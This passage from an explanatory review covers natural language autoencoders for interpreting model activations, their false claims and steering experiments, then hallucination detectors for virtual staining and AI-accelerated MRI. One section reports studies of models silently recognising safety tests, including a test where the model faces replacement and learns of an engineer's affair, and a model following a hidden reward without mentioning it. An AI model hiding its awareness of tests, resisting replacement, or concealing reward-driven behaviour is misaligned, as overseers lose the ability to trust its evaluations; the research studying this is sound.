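In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) repeated the test on a released system for Qwen2.5-7B, using another model to do the rewriting. Scores measured the change in the reconstruction, from 0 for no change to 100 per cent for a change as large as substituting another conversation's explanation would cause. The median rewrite scored 2.1 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for shuffling all the words. However, 5 per cent of the rewrites scored more than 25 per cent, with no apparent cause in their wording. The rewriting model also came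 from the same family as the autoencoder, so the two could share conventions that an outsider would not.

Another precaution is to use a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer and so could not have learned a private code from it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the original reconstructor's scores with those of an independent one.

These tests can show that the information lies in an explanation's meaning, but not that the meaning is correct. If an explanation of a text about dogs describes cats, a good French translation of the explanation will also describe cats, and the reconstructor may recover the activation equally well from both.

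### Which claims to believe

One explanation from Anthropic's verbalizer attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. To measure how often such errors occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each one against the text that Opus 4.6 had been processing. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about named people, places or works, and 24 per cent of claims about finer details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but also named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

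The reconstruction score is meant to be a proxy for the quality of an explanation. It kept improving throughout training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

The researchers looked for signs that would help a reader tell true claims from false ones. In one test, they deleted a single claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results varied so much that they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. Deleting false claims related to the subject of the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. This makes sense if the reconstructor relies on the general subject, since even the name of the wrong Korean king indicates that the text is about Korean history.

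The researchers also generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final explanation was more likely to be true if it had appeared in earlier ones. They recommend looking for themes that recur across explanations. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so mistakes can recur too. Checking for recurrence therefore helps more with random inventions than with systematic ones.

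Denamganaï tested more directly whether the reconstructor can distinguish a true claim from a false one. For each conversation, the test compared the verbalizer's explanation with several alternatives to see which produced a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's explanation produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. When the alternative differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the verbalizer's explanation was closer only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 47.1 to 72.8), which is compatible with guessing.

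Geometry explains why one claim has so little influence. The reconstruction typically points about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token turns it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error, θ, is then given by

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which makes θ about 22.06 degrees. The error grows by only 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by an average of 1.78 degrees. Changing the words did more harm than changing the facts.

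This experiment assumes, as Denamganaï states, that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. That is a weakness, because verbalizers invent many details. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, there is no reason for "trademark" to be preferred over "copyright". Some of the near-chance result may therefore come from original claims that were already false. The experiment also covers only claims about the conversation, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning a model's plans or suspicions.

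Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly. Similarly, everyone in an office may know who is nicknamed "Lefty", even if he is right-handed.

### Changing behaviour by editing an explanation

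If an explanation describes something the model is really using, editing the explanation should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its next rhyme. The researchers rewrote the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, as the direction in which to push the activation:

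$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The reported success rate was roughly 50 per cent, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

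This shows that the reconstructor can turn the difference between two texts into a change that affects the model's writing. It is less informative about the verbalizer, because a reconstructor that had learned what "rabbit" and "mouse" mean might produce a similar direction from two explanations a person made up. The change may also have made words about mice more likely in general, without altering a plan.

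In another experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and shifted the activation to match, odd answers became more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer. It also had more effect than a random shift. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce that behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

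Explanations can also lead to predictions that can be checked against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the reply began, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose replies had been left in the original language, and they then found such data. This finding supports the explanations more strongly than another plausible explanation would have, because the prediction could have turned out to be false.

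### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests often place a model in an invented situation to see whether it will do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is less reassuring. Sometimes it mentions the suspicion in its written reasoning. When it doesn't, the explanation of an activation sometimes still includes a phrase such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

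That explanation can't be checked against a known answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make a model more or less likely to suspect it is being tested, then looked at whether their measure rose or fell as expected.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and generated an explanation for each token. An LLM then looked for explanations that clearly referred to a test, and flagged a transcript if it found at least one. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the LLM on 97 per cent of them. This means that the LLM was good at recognising explanations that refer to tests, but not that the explanations were correct.

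Tests produced more flags than ordinary use, as expected. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. The rate was 16 per cent in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate for conversations from ordinary users was below 1 per cent. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests.

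The researchers then altered the activations directly. They took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that said it was being tested and those for a similar prompt that did not, and used this difference as a direction. Shifting the activations in this direction increased the number of flags in all six tests, and shifting them the opposite way reduced it. The prompts stayed the same, so the measure depended on more than the wording of the test.

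Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every test, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Each result has another possible explanation. The verbalizer might identify an exam question as a test from its content, even if the model under study had not. Rewriting the question could then reduce the flags without changing whether the model recognized a test. The altered activations are better evidence on this point, but the researchers derived the direction from a prompt about testing. The verbalizer may therefore have detected the idea of a test that they had added, which may differ from the model's own recognition of one. Still, each of the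 three results would require a different coincidence, so together they make it likely that the measure tracks something about the model's recognition of tests.

That conclusion applies to comparisons between groups of transcripts. It provides much less support for any one explanation. Because 50 explanations contribute to each verdict, rare mistakes add up. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, the share of transcripts with a false flag would be

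$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 per cent. The researchers use the rate of 4 per cent from their coding transcripts as a rough estimate of background noise. If the same noise affected the destructive-coding test, up to a quarter of its flagged transcripts could be false alarms. The test would still have an unusually high rate, but nobody could tell which transcripts deserved the flag.

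The model may also have been suspicious even when the measure raises no flag. In the blackmail test, the measure found fewer signs of awareness than the model's written reasoning contained. The written suspicion took up a small part of a long response, so the 50 tokens usually did not include it, and even explanations for neighbouring tokens did not mention it. Covering every token of a long transcript is impractical because each explanation can take about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests or conditions, and warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time.

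### A warm start made of false descriptions

The loss does not require explanations to be true. In 2026, another group of researchers tested what happens when training begins with false ones, using Anthropic's released code and the model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained several autoencoders in the same way, changing only the instructions Claude followed to write the warm-start summaries.

They began with content unrelated to the activations. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", borrowed from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add it every time. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because a fixed sentence takes up space without giving any information about the activation. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, and mentions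 of it fell to 9 per cent of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. Training is therefore good at removing content that doesn't help the reconstructor.

False content can still help. For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write something related but untrue. One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, and Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. The researchers then generated explanations for 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim in them was true of the text. They call a claim that is true of the text "plausible", because it might still be false of the model's computation.

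| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. No one could have told from the reconstruction scores alone which system had learned from false descriptions. Training made that system slightly more truthful but reduced the normal system's plausible claims by almost two-thirds.

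The researchers suggest two explanations, one of which is that a few true details are enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token contributes far more to the reconstruction than the rest of the summary. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only that final paragraph of each summary, and the resulting system explained 0.67 of the variance.

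The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages when a passage is about crafts, and battles when it is about politics, the reconstructor can learn to treat "fishing villages" as a sign of crafts. The false claim would then carry information about the text. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

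In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers later tried a warm start in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It quoted badly, and the round trip at first explained only 0.19 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67. After this training, the verbalizer wrote loose imitations of the original, sometimes with the right subject but the wrong details. In one case it matched the tone of an ancient Greek text but got the theme wrong. The researcher calls this a quick experiment and has limited confidence in it. Still, it suggests that very different kinds of text can score well on the same loss.

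These results all come from one small, fairly old model. The researchers also used only 20,000 documents, while Anthropic's configuration used 100,000 and explained 0.75 of the variance. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 did not show the same low rates of plausible claims. Its explanations were far more often true of the text, even though it explained only 0.61 of the variance. Anthropic also did not find that training made claims less accurate. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the models, the amount of data or the way each group judged the claims. Nobody seems to have repeated the false warm start on a large model.

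Later work has started to change what training rewards. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* claims that a different reward reduces invented content, although its full paper is still in preparation. Denamganaï proposes training the system to prefer true explanations to closely matched false ones, which would require knowing which explanations are false. A program can check claims about the text against the text itself, but nobody has labels for claims about what a model plans or suspects.

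## Automatic detectors of invented content

A detector of invented content scores each new output for how suspicious it is. It receives no reference output, but its developers can test it on cases where they know the correct output and withhold it from the detector. They often summarise the results by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen output with invented content scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

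Language-model judges detect invented content by checking the output against the source. Other detectors look for signs that the generator was guessing, or are trained on examples of invented content. These detectors don't need individual claims to check, so they can also be used on microscope images and MR scans.

### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model has no basis for a detail, it may produce a different one each time it answers. In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales used this idea in SelfCheckGPT, which generates several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the first. They tested it on biographies written by GPT-3, using labels from people who had compared the sentences with Wikipedia.

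Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls into group c, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups with different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions with known answers. Its AUC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.69 for a version that treats every wording as a different answer.

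Suppose a patient's notes record an allergy to an antibiotic without naming it, and a model writes a referral letter from them. In ten sampled letters, the model names penicillin four times, erythromycin three times and doxycycline three times. The entropy is

$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 2 \times 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 1.09$$

which is almost the maximum for three groups, so the detector flags the letter. A second model names penicillin in all ten letters, perhaps because its training data mention that allergy most often. There is now only one group, and the entropy is zero. SelfCheckGPT finds nothing either, since the other letters support the first. But the notes still don't name the drug, so all ten letters contain the same invention.

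More samples would hardly help. If the second model names penicillin 95 per cent of the time, all ten letters agree in 60 per cent of cases (0.95¹⁰), and in most of the others only one letter differs. A threshold low enough to catch one differing letter would also flag a faithful model that makes one error in ten attempts. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, not errors that a model repeats consistently.

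SelfCheckGPT also raises false alarms. Ten faithful letters based on the same long notes may include different facts, and only the first may mention that the patient smokes. SelfCheckGPT would find no support for that sentence in the other letters, although the notes support it.

### Agreement among separately trained networks

For images, the equivalent signal is how much each pixel varies across repeated reconstructions. In the earlier two-pixel example, a system that returns (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally often has a variance of 16 at each pixel, while one that always returns (9, 1) has zero variance.

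Many image translators are of this second kind, because they always give the same output for the same input. A developer can instead train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs, a method called a deep ensemble.

Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, tested deep ensembles on virtual staining. Pathologists normally dye a thin slice of tissue to make its structures visible under a microscope. Virtual staining generates the dyed image from a picture of undyed tissue, or of tissue with a different dye. For each of seven such tasks in prostate, kidney and breast cancer, the researchers trained each of two kinds of network ten times, for a total of 140 models. They withheld the real stained images of the test tissue from the detectors and used them to measure the quality of each virtual image,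 by default with three standard similarity measures. In the four breast-cancer tasks, the real image showed a neighbouring slice, so even a perfect virtual stain would not have matched it exactly.

To score a detector, they reject its most suspicious images in turn and calculate the average quality of those that remain after each rejection. Let $A_{det}$ be the mean of these averages. Let $A_{rand}$ be the same figure for rejection at random, and $A_{best}$ the figure for rejection in order of true quality. The score is

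$$\frac{A_{det} - A_{rand}}{A_{best} - A_{rand}}$$

Suppose three images have a quality of 8, and a fourth, full of invented content, has a quality of 0. The average is 6 before any rejection. If a detector rejects the bad image first, the average is 8 after each of the three rejections, and the detector scores 100 per cent. It scores 56 per cent if it rejects the bad image second, and −11 per cent, slightly worse than chance, if it rejects it third.

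Averaged over the 14 combinations of task and network, ensembles of four scored 13.3 per cent and ensembles of ten scored 42.4 per cent. Disagreement among networks is therefore a useful warning, but it requires training ten of them. In one combination, even ten networks scored only 8.1 per cent. Oh and colleagues suggest that networks of the same design can "hallucinate alike", because shared assumptions lead them to the same wrong structure. Their outputs then agree, and the error goes undetected, as in the penicillin example. Oh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and they mention poor calibration of the individual networks as another possible cause.

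### Repeated cycles between stained and unstained images

AQuA, from Aydogan Ozcan's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a different signal, the way an image changes when two networks pass it back and forth. Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025. The input is an autofluorescence image, which records the faint natural glow of undyed tissue under suitable light.

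1. The staining network turns the autofluorescence image into a virtually stained one.
2. A reverse network turns the stained image back into an autofluorescence image.
3. The two networks repeat these steps, each starting from the other's latest output, and AQuA keeps the images that they produce.
4. A classifier receives the whole sequence and decides whether the original stained image is acceptable. It has learned to do this from sequences with known labels.

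Repeating the round trip can expose an error too small to notice after one cycle. If each cycle enlarges a deviation by 10 per cent, five cycles enlarge it by 61 per cent. The classifier can also learn which changes are harmless, whereas a simple round-trip test requires someone to decide how much difference is acceptable.

Huang and colleagues tested AQuA on lung and kidney tissue. Without access to the chemically stained images, it separated acceptable from unacceptable virtual stains with 99.8 per cent accuracy and matched pathologists' judgements 98.5 per cent of the time. They also report that it detected realistic invented content that would have misled pathologists. In external tests, it detected types of invented content that were absent from its training data, as well as artefacts from ordinary chemical staining.

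Oh and colleagues object to how the validation behind these high figures defined a bad image. It classed staining networks as "good" or "poor" by the state of their training, but a well-trained network can still invent tissue. If half the test images came from a finished network and half from one whose training stopped early, a classifier could score nearly 100 per cent by recognising the unfinished network's style, while passing every invention by the finished one. A hospital would use only the finished network, so this test would leave out the inventions that matter to it.

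The rearrangements described earlier also limit AQuA. If the reverse network exactly undoes an exchange of patients, every cycle is identical, leaving no drift for a classifier to find. Real networks reverse each other only approximately, so AQuA has some drift to detect, but the amount need not reflect the size of the error.

Oh and colleagues did not run AQuA itself, but on the four tasks where they had trained CycleGAN, they used the difference between the input and its reconstruction after one cycle as a detector. It scored 3.3 per cent on average, hardly better than rejecting images at random. A related detector, which compares the two images using features from the source discriminator, scored −3.8 per cent. Neither had AQuA's repeated cycles or trained classifier, and Oh and colleagues accept that more careful tuning might have improved them. Still, the results are a reason not to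 treat reconstruction error as a measure of faithfulness for a single image.

### Signals inside the generator

Oh and colleagues divide inventions by how closely they resemble genuine images. A low-realism invention looks unlike real stained tissue, as when a network's output collapses into a repeated pattern. A high-realism invention could pass for another patient's tissue but does not match this patient's. For example, a virtual stain may lack many of the cell nuclei that the real slide shows, or replace one tissue structure with another.

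A discriminator can at best detect the first kind, because it evaluates only whether an image could be genuine. When the researchers used its output as a detector, it scored −0.7 per cent on average. Searching for unusual inputs is also unreliable, because the researchers' networks translated many blurred or otherwise unusual images well and made mistakes on ordinary ones.

Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP) checks the generator's intermediate values for warning signs. It uses a calibration set of inputs whose real stained images are available. NHP discards the inputs that the generator translated worst, runs the rest through the generator and records the activations at one layer, averaged over each image. These records form a bank of internal states that led to good translations.

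For a new input, NHP takes the activations z at the same layer and finds the distance r from z to its k-th nearest neighbour in the bank, after scaling all the lists of numbers to the same length. The confidence score is

$$f = -\,r\,\|z\|^{\gamma}$$

A large distance lowers the confidence because the generator is in a state unlike those that led to good results. The exponent γ sets how much the overall strength of the activations counts. NHP selects the layer, k, γ and the share of images to discard by trying many combinations on calibration cases with known answers.

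NHP averaged 52.4 per cent over the 14 combinations and outscored the ensemble of ten networks in all but one of them. It needs no second network or repeated runs, and searching the bank takes very little time. Its score fell to 40.1 per cent when the bad translations stayed in the bank. In most of the tasks where the researchers tried smaller calibration sets, 100 to 200 images were enough, but one task needed about 1,000.

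NHP's performance depended on how quality was defined. When Oh and colleagues also measured quality on the prostate task with networks trained on pathology images, NHP scored 33.4 per cent and the ensemble of ten scored 35.2. A pathologist who compared 22 pairs of high-confidence and low-confidence images agreed with NHP only moderately. NHP may also learn to treat a good translation as a bad one, because a virtual image gets a low quality score if it correctly lacks a fold or bubble that appears in the real reference slide.

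For each task, Oh and colleagues ranked 20 models by the average quality of their outputs and by how well NHP picked out their worst ones. Models that ranked higher on quality often ranked lower on detection, so someone relying on a detector could receive more undetected inventions from a better model. Suppose one model invents content in 10 of 100 images and the detector catches 8, while a better model does so in only 5 but the detector catches 1. The user then receives four undetected inventions from the better model and two from the worse one.

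Oh and colleagues speculate that the internal states of stronger models fall in a narrower range, which makes good and bad translations harder to tell apart. This would weaken detectors like NHP but might not affect those that use a different signal, although the ensembles and discriminators the researchers tried did no better on these models. Comparing generators only on average quality may therefore favour one whose remaining errors are harder to find.

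### Planting inventions to train a detector

A detector can also learn to recognise invented content from many examples, but people have to label the examples first, and experts often disagree about them. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) had two experts mark invented content in 50 images and found low agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). They therefore built a system that inserts invented content at known locations, so the images are already labelled.

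HalluGen takes a brain scan x and applies a measurement process A, which blurs the scan and reduces its resolution, to simulate the data y that a cheaper, low-field MR scanner might have recorded. A diffusion model then reconstructs the scan from y. At each step, Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a standard reconstruction method, adjusts the current estimate x̂ to bring A(x̂) closer to y. HalluGen changes this adjustment inside one to three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 256 by 256 image.

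To plant an error that conflicts with the data, HalluGen reverses the adjustment inside the patch and pushes A(x̂) away from y. Kim and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination. To plant one that fits the data, which they call extrinsic, HalluGen keeps the adjustment everywhere and adds a push away from the true scan. If m marks the patch, the change to the estimate is

$$-\lambda\,\nabla\|y - A(\hat{x})\|^2 + \gamma\,\nabla\|m \odot (\hat{x} - x)\|^2$$

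The first term reduces the conflict with the data, and the second increases the difference from the truth inside the patch. A third term, omitted here, does the same for features from a trained image network, so that the patch changes in structure as well as brightness. The pushing stops for the last ten steps, which lets the diffusion model smooth the patch into its surroundings. A final check rejects images whose planted error is too weak or of the wrong type.

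Kim and colleagues reconstructed each of 1,450 slices three times, once normally, once with intrinsic errors and once with extrinsic errors, which gave 4,350 images. In the patches where they planted errors, the overlap between the tissue types in the output and in the true scan fell from 0.86 for ordinary reconstructions to 0.36. The mean squared conflict with the data in these patches was 0.003 for images with extrinsic errors and 0.006 for ordinary reconstructions, so a data-consistency check would have given the images with extrinsic errors the better score.

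The researchers used the collection for two purposes. The first was to develop SHAFE, a measure that compares an output with the true scan. It calculates the difference in features patch by patch and gives the largest differences most of the weight. Suppose an image has 256 patches, of which 255 differ from the truth by 0.01 and one, with an invented structure, differs by 0.11. The plain average is 0.0104, almost the same as for a clean image. With the weighting that Kim and colleagues use for one version of SHAFE, the result is 0.109. SHAFE is useful for comparing restoration methods on test cases, but it can't check a new patient's scan because it needs the true one.

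The second purpose was to train a detector that doesn't need the true scan. This detector, a small convolutional network, estimates from the output and the recorded data whether the output contains invented content. The table gives the AUC of both, with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, for comparison. The real errors come from 300 hand-labelled outputs of three existing restoration systems.

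| Method | Needs the true scan | Planted errors that conflict with the data | Planted errors that fit the data | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE (DINOv3 features) | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained detector | No | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

As expected, the detector did best on errors that conflict with the recorded data. For planted errors that fit the data, it has to rely on how probable the anatomy looks or on traces left by the planting. Kim and colleagues state that they trained it on the full set of 4,350 images and tested it on 702 held-out ones, but they do not explain how the two sets relate. If the sets overlap, the first two figures are too high, though the figure for real errors is unaffected.

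### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The AUC of 0.73 on real outputs is the best evidence that detectors learn, at least in part, to recognize invented content, since a detector that had learned only the traces left by planting inventions should have scored about 0.5. The result is still modest, because the detector ranks a real output with an invention and one without in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Unreliable labels may account for some of these errors, since the experts often disagreed.

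Kim and colleagues also asked two experts to pick out the planted images from a set that included ordinary DPS reconstructions. They were right 50.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, so the planted errors are plausible. They can still differ from the errors that restoration systems make by themselves, and testing this would require comparing the two kinds. A network may also detect regularities that people cannot see, as CycleGAN's reverse network did with the signals hidden in maps.

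There are some reasons to expect HalluGen's planted errors to differ from those a restoration system makes. HalluGen confines errors to a few small patches, whereas a restoration system can distort a whole region. It chooses patches with plenty of structure, partly because planting an error in smooth tissue seldom works, but a radiologist might worry about exactly that kind of error, such as a false lesion in smooth tissue. The scans all come from healthy adults, so the collection has no example of a system removing a real tumour.

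The examples labelled clean may also contain invented content. They are DPS reconstructions, and DPS is imperfect, with an overlap of 0.86 with the true tissue. If some of its errors are inventions, the detector learns to accept them. A developer could reduce this problem by first using the true scans to remove the worst reconstructions, much as NHP does when it builds its bank.

### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

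A detector's score becomes useful once someone sets the threshold above which a person checks the output. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using cases with known answers, and it guarantees a limit on how often invented content goes undetected, whichever detector produced the scores.

Suppose a hospital has 99 outputs that it knows to contain inventions, and wants to miss no more than 10 per cent of future ones. It sorts the 99 suspicion scores from lowest to highest, takes the tenth lowest as the threshold, and flags every new output that scores at least as high. If a new output with an invention comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among them. It falls below the threshold only if it lands in one of the first ten, so

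$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{10}{99 + 1} = 10\%$$

With n known inventions and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With only eight known inventions and α at 10 per cent, k is zero, so the hospital would have to flag everything.

The same reasoning can put a margin of error around an output. If the hospital has 99 reconstructions with known true scans and measures the error of each, the 90th smallest error is a margin that will cover at least 90 per cent of future cases. This conformal margin is usually narrower than the worst-case bounds on invented detail described earlier, because it may fail for one patient in ten, while those bounds hold for every object in a specified set.

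A detector can meet the guarantee and still be useless. After calibration, one that assigned scores at random would miss no more than 10 per cent of inventions, but only by flagging about 90 per cent of all outputs, including faithful ones. The signals described above determine how many false alarms the hospital must accept for a given miss rate.

The 10 per cent limit also applies to the average over all inventions. If one in twenty inventions is a false tumour, the detector could miss all of them and still stay below the limit. The hospital can calibrate separately for false tumours, but it would need at least 19 known examples to limit the miss rate to 5 per cent.

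The calibration examples must resemble future cases, and this assumption is the one most likely to fail in practice. A new scanner, a different group of patients or an update to the generator can change the scores, and the guarantee then no longer holds for the old threshold. Calibrating on HalluGen's images would provide plenty of known inventions, but the guarantee would cover only inventions planted by HalluGen. To extend it to the generator's own errors, the hospital would first have to find some of them by obtaining the correct output for a sample of its cases.

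## What expert readers and users found

Some hospitals do get a second result for the same patient, to find out whether a faster scan can replace the one they already use. What radiologists can reveal about invented content in these scans depends on what they could compare each image with and whether they knew how it was made.

Much of this evidence comes from accelerated MRI, which shortens scans by collecting less data. Collecting less data makes an image noisier or less sharp. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) reports that AI tools for faster scanning have rapidly entered clinical use. One such tool is Deep Resolve Boost, from Siemens Healthineers.

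### Good images with new artefacts

Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for neuroradiology*, compared accelerated brain scans with standard ones, sequence by sequence. A sequence is a set of images made with one combination of scanner settings. According to the results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, and it matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7 per cent of sequences. However, 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly delineated.

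If the percentages for quality and new artefacts refer to the same sequences, at least 79.3 per cent of them (94.5 + 84.8 − 100) had both acceptable quality and a new artefact. Both can occur together because a quality grade describes the whole image, while an artefact may occupy a small part of it. Removing noise improves the whole image, so the grade can rise even if a false spot appears in one place. "Good or fair" is also a broad category that can include images with visible flaws.

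For two patients in the study, the accelerated FLAIR images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but they also had new marks in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

That comparison works because each sequence is a separate measurement. A mark that software creates while reconstructing one sequence is unlikely to reappear in the same place in another, but a real lesion often will. But some lesions show up well on only one type of image, so a lesion that is absent from a less sensitive sequence may still be real. The check would also be less reliable if a hospital accelerated every sequence with the same software, since the networks might make related mistakes.

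The 84.8 per cent figure counts artefacts, many of which a radiologist may recognise as such. An error in a case from Bern could more easily have led to a wrong diagnosis. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient whose hip was scanned by MR with the leg under traction, which separates the surfaces of the joint. In the image reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost, cartilage appeared to have peeled away from the bone, but the conventional scan showed that it had not. Without the conventional scan, the patient's doctors could have planned treatment for damage that did not exist. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it gives later researchers a specific error to look for.

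### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Radiologists had seen similar invented details in images from research systems several years earlier. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, eight groups submitted systems that reconstructed brain scans from a fraction of the usual data, while the organisers held back the complete scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI challenge for machine learning MR image reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) reports that one reconstruction contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had a bright line that resembled a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and a third showed a groove or vessel that the patient did not have.

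These all looked like normal anatomy, so a radiologist searching for disease would have little reason to question them. The organisers could identify them because they had the complete scans. The challenge's automatic score, structural similarity, did little to reveal them because it averages over the whole image. The same team came first on that score and in the radiologists' ratings, but a doctor can't use either ranking to tell whether a particular vessel is real.

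The systems are now old, so how often they invented content is weak evidence about current products. The Bern hip scan and the brain scans with false marks show that the same kind of error later occurred with commercial software.

### What image-quality ratings leave out

In many reader studies of accelerated MRI, readers rate image quality. Lyo and colleagues, in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, scanned 26 patients with both a conventional method and Siemens's Deep Resolve, producing 113 pairs of sequences. Four neuroradiologists rated them on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced which image. The average scores were slightly above neutral, at 3.51 for both signal-to-noise ratio and the delineation of structures, and 3.56 for overall quality.

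The readers hardly agreed with one another. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the images rather than from the readers, was between 0.06 and 0.33. Lyo and colleagues take the inconsistent differences as a sign that the two methods are functionally equivalent. Equivalent images would produce low agreement, but so would images that differed in ways that each reader noticed or weighed differently. These figures therefore can't establish equivalence.

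Blinding prevents readers from favouring a method because of its reputation, but it doesn't help if nobody asks them whether the structures in the images are real. In Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, three blinded readers rated 150 knee examinations, half of them made with deep learning. They scored overall quality, anatomical delineation, suppression of the signal from fat, and artefacts caused by movement or foreign bodies. A false tear in a ligament might not lower any of these scores, and one with crisp edges might raise the delineation score.

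Readers' confidence doesn't show that an image is accurate either. *Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients*, a study of 38 patients, found that deep learning improved ratings for sharpness, contrast and diagnostic confidence. One reader saw slightly more artefacts, which the paper says didn't affect confidence. That is reassuring if the reader correctly dismissed the artefacts, but someone who mistook one for a lesion could be equally confident.

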